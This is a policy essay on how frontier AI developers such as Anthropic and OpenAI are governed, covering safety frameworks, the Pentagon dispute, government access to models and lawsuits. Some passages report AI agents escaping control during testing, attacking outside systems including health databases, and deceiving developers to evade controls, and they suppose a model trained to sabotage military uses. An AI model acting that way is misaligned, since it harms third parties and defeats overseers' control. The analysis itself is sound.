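Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must prove their systems are safe and whether the proof is good enough. That would solve the problem of careless rivals better than any company's promise could. In preferring it, Anthropic also in effect admits that developers should not be the final judges of their own safety.

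### A weaker policy or a legal minimum?

OpenAI still promises to stop, but it left that promise out of the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, the document that the law can enforce. Not For Private Gain calls the framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists several provisions that are missing or weaker.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
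|---|---|---|
| What happens at the highest level of danger? | Development stops until safeguards are adequate | No explicit duty to stop development |
| Do outsiders test models and safeguards? | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| What does the Safety Advisory Group do? | Assesses threats, thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations that inform the justification for accepting risk |
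| Does it cover models used only inside the company? | Yes | Only in some cases, for risks from evading oversight |

The most important difference is that the new framework doesn't require OpenAI to stop development. Its highest tier for cyberattacks describes almost the same ability that led OpenAI to rate its Astra model Critical. If OpenAI kept developing such a model without adequate safeguards, it would break its voluntary policy but might not break the new framework, which is the one that exposes it to legal penalties.

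OpenAI presents the new document as a legal minimum. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. A company has a sensible reason to set harder targets in a separate voluntary policy, because if it could be fined for missing any target it published, its lawyers would advise it to publish only easy ones.

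The legal document is also stricter in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is not among the three areas where the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop at Critical. OpenAI admits that its approach to this risk is still exploratory. OpenAI must also assess the legal document every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Its legal department oversees revisions and presents material ones to the SSC "for oversight", which does not seem to require the committee's consent.

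Both readings are plausible while the two documents coexist, but the rewritten Preparedness Framework should help settle the question. If OpenAI keeps the duty to stop, the legal framework will look like a minimum beneath a stronger policy. If OpenAI removes it, the critics will have been right that the weaker legal framework was a sign of where the company was heading.

### Can outsiders tell whether companies keep their promises?

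The most systematic check on whether companies keep their commitments concerns an older set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments.

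OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have had excellent security for its models and published nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The study measures whether companies show that they keep their promises, not whether they keep them, so companies that write long reports have an advantage over those that do the work without publicizing it.

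Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index can give a company credit for good practices it never promised, so the grades are a better guide to safety than to honesty. A company that keeps modest promises could score lower than one that breaks ambitious promises.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments in the restructuring agreements more directly, one at a time. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because it saw no sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant", one partially compliant and one uncertain, and it was too early to judge the other two. The group presumed compliance because it lacked the information to say more, not out of favouritism, since it had campaigned against the restructuring.

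Public documents are especially poor evidence of whether a promise changed a decision. OpenAI committed to reviewing its Preparedness Framework at least once a year and updating it if necessary. By September 2026, the published text was 17 months old. The website would look the same whether OpenAI had reviewed the framework on time and found nothing to change or had forgotten to review it.

Some breaches become public only because the company admits them. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some evaluations, which could make a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

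Its current policy makes such lapses easier to find. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports. An outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but does not judge whether the resulting decisions were good.

### When is a revision learning, and when is it evasion?

A policy that never changed would be dangerous because AI changes so quickly. The first frameworks contained tests that soon became outdated, and keeping them would have wasted the testers' time. But a company can describe almost any weakening of its commitments as the result of learning, so outsiders need some way to tell which changes are justified.

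Timing is one clue to why a company changed a rule, because it has less to gain from a change made long before the rule applies than from one made just as the rule becomes burdensome. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the standard to a model for the first time.

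Anthropic's reason was that the main danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat its safeguards than through theft by an employee. That may be correct, but the timing makes it reasonable to ask whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if it had already met the stricter standard.

The February 2026 rewrite is harder to judge. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research. Crossing it would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic was already publishing such reports, so it was not obviously escaping an immediate pause. The company also said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals continued. Withdrawing a promise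 before it becomes hard to keep is more honest than waiting and breaking it, though people who had relied on the promise still lose its protection.

Advance notice gives critics time to object. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a weaker rule until that day. OpenAI gave earlier notice, announcing in August that it would rewrite its framework, but it rated Astra Critical before finishing the new text.

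A company's reasons are easier to assess when it explains what it gave up as well as what it gained. Anthropic does this fairly well. Its policy includes a changelog and says that the company cannot commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. In July 2026, it also explained why it had narrowed its threshold for automated research. A model would no longer cross the threshold by greatly speeding up research if other factors held the overall pace of progress steady. Readers can disagree with that choice because Anthropic described it. Altman was silent about the promise to assist a rival, so readers have much less to discuss.

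Insiders approve changes to these commitments at both companies. Anthropic's board must consult the LTBT but does not need its consent, even though the trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports. It would make sense to give the trustees a veto over any change that weakens a commitment, and OpenAI could give the SSC the same power. Either company could also let stricter rules take effect immediately but delay weaker ones by 60 days, except in emergencies. The delay would make it harder to escape a rule just before a launch, and a company that was changing a rule because of something it had learned could usually wait.

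## What happens when a company and an elected government disagree?

In the same month that Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause training, it refused to drop two restrictions on the use of its Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons that kill. The government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. One court has since ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon, and the case is not over.

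A few weeks later, Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit serious software flaws. This time the government wanted early access rather than fewer restrictions, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an order to arrange such access for future models.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always excluded the two disputed uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

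In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its positions on weapons and surveillance. On weapons, it argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. The company is well placed to make this technical judgement about its own product. On surveillance, it argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but also that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Knowing how a model works gives Anthropic no special authority on whether the law is adequate.

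On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

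Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had also conducted the negotiations by email with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. It is unclear whether Anthropic's board voted on the refusal or whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) was consulted beforehand. Anthropic later estimated that the full sanctions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and a board would normally want to make a decision that large itself. Delaware's safe harbour would probably have protected directors who approved the refusal.

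### Sanctions and two rulings

On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the military's contractors and suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal in early March under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under the newer law.

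| Sanction | What it did | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Claude | The California court found it retaliatory and ruled that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully in following it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Told military suppliers to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic | The California court ruled that he had no authority to impose it |
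| Designation under the older law, known as section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | The California court set it aside on August 27 |
| Designation under a 2018 procurement security law | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25, by two votes to one |

The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The day after the Pentagon completed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract, which would be odd if the Pentagon suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

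The 2018 law is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that a supplier can pose this risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

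The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit held that it excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, while Lin held that it would not have imposed its sanctions without the company's public statements. Both could cite the memorandum justifying the designation, in which Michael complained about Anthropic's terms of service and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The contract dispute is a plausible reason for removing Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, but it does not explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

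The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

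A victory for Anthropic might not bring the Pentagon back as a customer. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work to other models. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its supplier.

### Could Anthropic have interfered with an operation?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Whether that is fair depends on what the company could do after delivering a model.

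Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the military's requests to Claude, and cannot alter the model or shut it down once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic might never have found out.

The D.C. Circuit's majority was more concerned about the next model, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training. A company that disapproved of some military use could in theory train a future version to do it badly. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before approving it, which should catch an obvious refusal but might miss a subtle weakness. This risk is real, but it applies to any developer's model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude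 was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its argument against Anthropic in particular was mainly that it did not trust the company.

Two incidents had damaged that trust. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation, which the press identified as the Maduro raid. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. The company suggested a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that Anthropic did not object to that use.

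The other incident is more troubling. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the alternative was no exceptions. But a company executive would then have had to approve or refuse a military action while it was under way. A flat prohibition is less intrusive, because commanders know about it in advance and can plan to use something else.

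### The argument for the government

Trump put the argument for political control crudely when he wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". The more careful version starts with accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can question the defense secretary, cut the budget or change the law. But nobody outside Anthropic can vote Amodei out, and even the company's own public stockholders have little say. Estlund asks experts "what makes you boss?", and the same question applies to a chief executive who decides which lawful military operations are acceptable.

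"Any lawful use" also has limits, because the law already restricts surveillance of Americans and legislators can restrict it further. If Anthropic thinks the law has fallen behind the technology, it can argue for a new law, as any citizen can. It has less claim to write the missing rule into a contract, because legislators don't debate the contract's terms and voters can't repeal them.

The armed forces also need reliable suppliers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The problem grows with the number of suppliers. If one bans autonomous weapons, another bans offensive hacking and a third bans work for certain allies, the armed forces have to check every plan against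 several companies' restrictions.

The power that let Anthropic set its two restrictions would also let another company forbid the use of its model to defend a country that its founder dislikes. People who praised Anthropic for setting its own limits would find it difficult to object on principle.

### The argument for the company

The simplest reply is that Anthropic declined a sale. It did not stop the government from building autonomous weapons or watching Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and by Hegseth's account there were plenty of others. Elected officials therefore still set defence policy, but had to carry it out without Anthropic's help. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business".

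The law also limits what elected officials may do on the public's behalf. Congress decided when a defense secretary may exclude a supplier, the Constitution protects critics of the government, and courts enforce both. An official who exceeds those limits is no longer carrying out the voters' instructions. On Lin's findings, officials exceeded them here, most clearly with the ban on contractors. The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens this argument as it applies to the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which two of the three judges considered lawful.

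A company's right to decline is weaker if using it brings a penalty designed for saboteurs. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". She thought the law did not cover a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Anthropic similarly complains in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The legal scholar Kevin Frazier adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

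The majority could answer that the Pentagon was only choosing what to put in its own systems. But an ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms buys something else, without also putting the supplier on a list that stops other companies from using the product in their work for that customer.

Neither argument applies well to people outside the United States. Anthropic's restriction on surveillance protected only Americans. An autonomous weapon that hit the wrong target would probably kill foreigners, who can't vote for the president or hold Anthropic to its terms. Anthropic's restriction on such weapons might have saved some of them, but they had no more say in it than in the Pentagon's policy.

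Anthropic's argument for refusing would be weaker if it were the only company able to supply something the country badly needed, because refusing would then come close to vetoing policy. The Defense Production Act exists for such cases, and using it would at least have required the government to say openly that it needed Claude. Since several suppliers were available, Anthropic could reasonably keep its two restrictions, and the Pentagon could reasonably stop buying. That did not justify the Pentagon interfering with Anthropic's unrelated customers, and Anthropic would not have been justified in demanding to approve operations one by one.

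### Did anyone at OpenAI review its Pentagon contract?

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the military. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. His criticism is weak evidence about the contract because he had just lost the business to a competitor. If the layer can block some requests, it may give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had, since Anthropic relied on written terms that it could not enforce.

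Some employees of OpenAI and Google, signing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the case's docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

Not For Private Gain asked whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed the contract, and OpenAI has not answered. The committee is supposed to oversee deployments, which include giving a model to the armed forces. Its specialists could also have challenged executives on technical issues such as Amodei's objection that current models are too unreliable for some military uses.

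The answer would also suggest whether OpenAI's directors treated the contract as a safety decision, in which they must ignore profit. OpenAI may have good reason to keep military details secret, but saying whether the committee reviewed the contract would not reveal any.

### A model that Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which would use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Mondaq describes Mythos as one of the first models able to find and exploit severe software flaws at scale without human guidance. Such a model helps whoever uses it first, so by limiting access, Anthropic could let defenders fix important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

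Anthropic chose who received Mythos. It briefed senior officials at several American agencies before releasing the model to anyone outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using it, while the White House budget office worked on rules for other agencies. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17.

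All this happened while the Pentagon was telling two courts that Anthropic was too dangerous to have in its systems. The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and helps to protect American ones, is part of the Defense Department. Lin cited the government's interest in Mythos as a reason to doubt that the government really feared sabotage.

Like Halden, the hypothetical company that gave 40 firms early access to a dangerous model, Anthropic had a stronger claim to withhold Mythos from the public than to choose who got protection first. Briefing officials improved the process because people with public responsibilities could object and prepare their own systems. But Anthropic did not need their permission. A bank in Brazil or a hospital in Kenya that ran the same vulnerable software had to hope that Anthropic, or someone Anthropic had chosen, would consider its needs.

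In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic decided alone that the military could not use Claude for certain purposes. It also decided alone, when it released Mythos, that most of the world could not have the model yet. Many people will approve of both decisions, which makes them legitimate in the descriptive sense, but that approval would not help anyone overturn the company's next decision.

### What the June order gave the government

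The Trump administration took more interest in models before their release because of Mythos and a similar OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Mondaq. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Under the order, the government invites developers to give it access to their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release (*Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, Washington Examiner, 2026). A draft had reportedly set the period at 90 days.

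The process starts with classified NSA tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes these tests as part of the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers, after consulting other agencies. The scheme adds to an older voluntary programme at the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

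The order did not give the government a veto, and developers take part voluntarily. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order contains no specifics on safety testing. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House denied it was overseeing AI models.

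The government mainly gained information, along with some chance of a delay. In the disputed launch, the company plans to release its model in ten days. If it offered the NSA the full 30 days, it would have to postpone the launch by almost three weeks, and the testers would get most of the extra month they wanted. TechTarget also expects that the reviews could delay some releases. But the company could offer less time or none, and the chief executive could launch even if the NSA confirmed the testers' fears.

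Few chief executives would refuse a voluntary government request lightly. The government is a large customer, and three months before the order it had shown what it might do to a company that refused a demand. A developer that hopes to win military contracts has good reason to treat such a request as more than voluntary. The government may therefore have more authority over releases in practice than the order formally gives it. Such informal pressure can stop a reckless launch, but a company pressured in private has no order to challenge in court, and the public may never learn why a model was late.

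The NSA is a capable reviewer, but it has its own interests. A model that finds unknown flaws in foreign computer systems is useful to a spy agency, which might prefer to exploit a flaw for a few weeks before anyone repairs it. Because the tests are classified, outsiders, including patients whose hospitals depend on the flawed software, cannot check whether the agency's advice serves public safety or its own operations.

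The NSA's findings could still strengthen the weaker side inside a company, because testers who warn about a model are harder to overrule when the NSA supports them. But if the findings go only to the executives who want to launch, those executives can keep them quiet. OpenAI could require staff to send any serious government warning directly to the SSC, and Anthropic could require staff to send it directly to the directors elected by the LTBT. Neither company would need the government's permission to adopt that rule.

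## Who outside the company can make it answer for a decision?

On November 16, 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. He wants a judge to order the company to change how it tests its models. The suit is probably the most serious attempt by an American state to make a frontier developer answer for a safety decision.

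Most outside bodies learn about a decision after the company has carried it out, when they can punish the company but cannot undo the harm. The European Commission has more power than most because it can order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

### What an attorney general can learn and order

California Attorney General Bonta's power over OpenAI comes partly from charity law. Donors give a charity money for a stated purpose, but the people it is supposed to help are often too numerous to check how it spends the money. California therefore makes its attorney general responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. According to the memorandum he signed with OpenAI, this responsibility covers nonprofits from other states that do business in California, such as the OpenAI Foundation.

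OpenAI has not conceded the extent of this power. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) denied that it had breached a "purported charitable trust". It set aside arguments about the scope of his office's authority and whether California or Delaware law applies.

The restructuring agreements avoid some of that dispute, because OpenAI consented to them. They also require senior company staff to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee to be available twice a year. Before the Foundation agrees to a major change, such as a change of control of the company, the office can hire experts to examine it at the Foundation's expense. The San Francisco Superior Court decides any dispute over whether OpenAI has kept its commitments. The memorandum sets no fines, so a judge who found a breach would most likely order OpenAI to comply.

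Some promises would be easy to enforce this way. For example, anyone can count the directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. The promise that matters most in the disputed launch, that directors will ignore profit in safety decisions, is much harder to enforce because Bonta would need emails, minutes or testimony to show what the directors had considered. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this promise, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, but a serious failure does not prove that directors considered profit.

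The public cannot make an attorney general act. Public Citizen, a consumer group, began writing to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about OpenAI in January 2024. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* (September 2025) urged California and Delaware to reject OpenAI's restructuring and dissolve the nonprofit, but both states let the restructuring proceed the next month. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a later appeal by more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups for Bonta to revisit the deal. He is not known to have reopened it.

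Delaware's attorney general approved the OpenAI deal after a review of more than a year, for which the state's Department of Justice hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. But attorneys general also have local interests. Voters in Delaware and California elect them, though the charity they supervise is meant to benefit all of humanity. The first promise in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions the company's jobs and tax revenue.

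### A lawsuit under older laws

In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of charity law. Unfair competition includes misleading the public, and a public nuisance is conduct that harms or endangers the community.

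California alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, while assuring the public that it kept strict control. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from such experiments.

The investigation has already produced new information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information.

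But the investigation also showed how a company can resist questions. Bonta's office served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the lawsuit proceeds, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over more evidence, which might show whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the models' earlier escapes.

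*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But this is a better argument for investigating more companies than for dropping the case. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the attorney general was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too. The laws in the November suit, unlike charity law, apply to developers without a nonprofit parent.

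The state is asking for penalties and an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a very large number of violations. The injunction could matter much more, because a judge could override the company on a safety decision by forbidding it to run certain tests without specified safeguards. But the judge would have to rely on experts, and the order might be out of date by the time it took effect.

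Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that the state's attorney general accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT and deceiving users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman as a defendant alongside the OpenAI companies. A judgment against Altman personally would give other chief executives a reason to listen to their testers that a fine on the company would not give them.

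### Who may sue the directors?

Only stockholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, and section 367 of Delaware's corporation law sets the minimum they must hold. Anthropic's listing lowered that minimum from 2% of the company to $2 million worth of its shares. A Reuters report carried by KSL put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, at which a 2% holding would be worth about $30 billion.

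The patient whose hospital lost its records has no such right, because the directors do not owe the patient that duty. The rule has a practical justification, since if a company's mission were to benefit humanity and every beneficiary could sue, any release or delay might end in court. But it leaves enforcement to stockholders, who have more reason to complain about lost profits than about risks to strangers.

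The patient could still sue for compensation for their own injury. OpenAI already faces lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for delusions and suicides. The patient would usually have to show that the company was at fault and that its product caused the harm. That would be difficult after a cyberattack, because the patient might never learn which model the attackers used.

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in seed money, challenged the company as a donor in *Musk v. Altman*, arguing that it had breached a charitable trust by pursuing profit. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he sought hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

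Musk had standing, the right to bring the case, only if the donations had created a trust. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would be inclined to block the restructuring then planned if they had. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert.

The judge later found the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial. Musk said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI objected that he had donated through an intermediary, but the judge ruled that this did not remove his standing to sue, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

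Musk lost on May 18, 2026, because he had missed the three-year deadline to sue. The jury took two hours to reach that finding after three weeks of testimony, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed this to the Daily Journal and said he planned to appeal.

After this case, a donor who attaches specific conditions to a gift and sues in time may still be able to enforce them. People who are only intended beneficiaries of the charity normally have to rely on the attorney general. The trial's testimony, including the SSC chair's account of two delayed releases, was more useful to the public than the verdict.

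### Do the new AI laws govern releases or only disclosure?

California and New York have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. These laws mainly require companies to describe what they do, while the European Union's AI Act also lets officials intervene.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
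| How quickly must companies report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can officials stop a release? | No | No | They can restrict or withdraw a model |

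SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risks. But the law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, so a company that commits to little in its framework is unlikely to violate it. In the disputed launch, the company could release the model on the original date, and its report would not have to mention that the testers had wanted another month.

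The reporting duty also has gaps. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that its own staff investigate an incident and decide whether the law requires a report. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have physically hurt anyone. Another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but excludes some behaviour during tests. These limits may help explain why Bonta's complaint cites older laws on its title page.

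Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). OpenAI denied it, and no penalty is publicly known.

Both states considered controlling releases directly. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal. Elected officials in both states have therefore considered who should decide on releases and left that to the companies. This gives developers a better claim to delegated authority than Delaware's general company law does, though only from two states.

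Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a company, test its model, require it to reduce the model's risks, and restrict or withdraw the model. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is legally responsible for the company's models in the EU, and the subsidiary's board oversees their most serious risks. OpenAI must update its report on a model if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. It also considers every six months whether reports on its most capable models need updating, but skips the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Skipping the update saves work, but customers may keep using the older model.

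Even in Europe, a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model. It could still release the disputed model in ten days, and the Commission would have to intervene afterwards. A patient in Lyon would at least have a regulator with power over the model, unlike a patient in Nairobi. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its strongest powers against a frontier developer.

Congress could override, or pre-empt, the American state laws. According to Public Citizen, OpenAI proposed in March 2025 that the federal government do this in exchange for "learnings and access" from AI companies. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, so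 federal legislation had not replaced the state laws.

### What a stock market listing reveals

Since its listing, Anthropic has had to publish financial results every quarter and describe the main risks to its business every year. It must also announce certain events within four business days, including a director's departure and most changes to its certificate of incorporation. If one of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's directors resigned now, the public would soon know that the trust's majority was in danger.

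Securities law exists to protect investors, so a company generally has to disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A safety team's objection may therefore stay private unless it could affect the share price. In the disputed launch, Anthropic would not normally have to announce that its testers had asked for more time.

A listed company faces greater legal risk from false statements. If Anthropic told investors that it followed its safety policy when it did not, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, could seek penalties. If the share price fell when this became known, investors could also sue over their losses. The hospital patient would receive nothing from either case, but the company would have a stronger reason to be honest.

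Anthropic's status as a "controlled company", which let Daniela Amodei join its nominating committee, also exempts it from Nasdaq's rules that a majority of directors be independent and that executives' pay be left to independent directors. Anthropic must still have an independent audit committee, but that committee's required work concerns the accounts, not model safety.

### Who hires the auditors?

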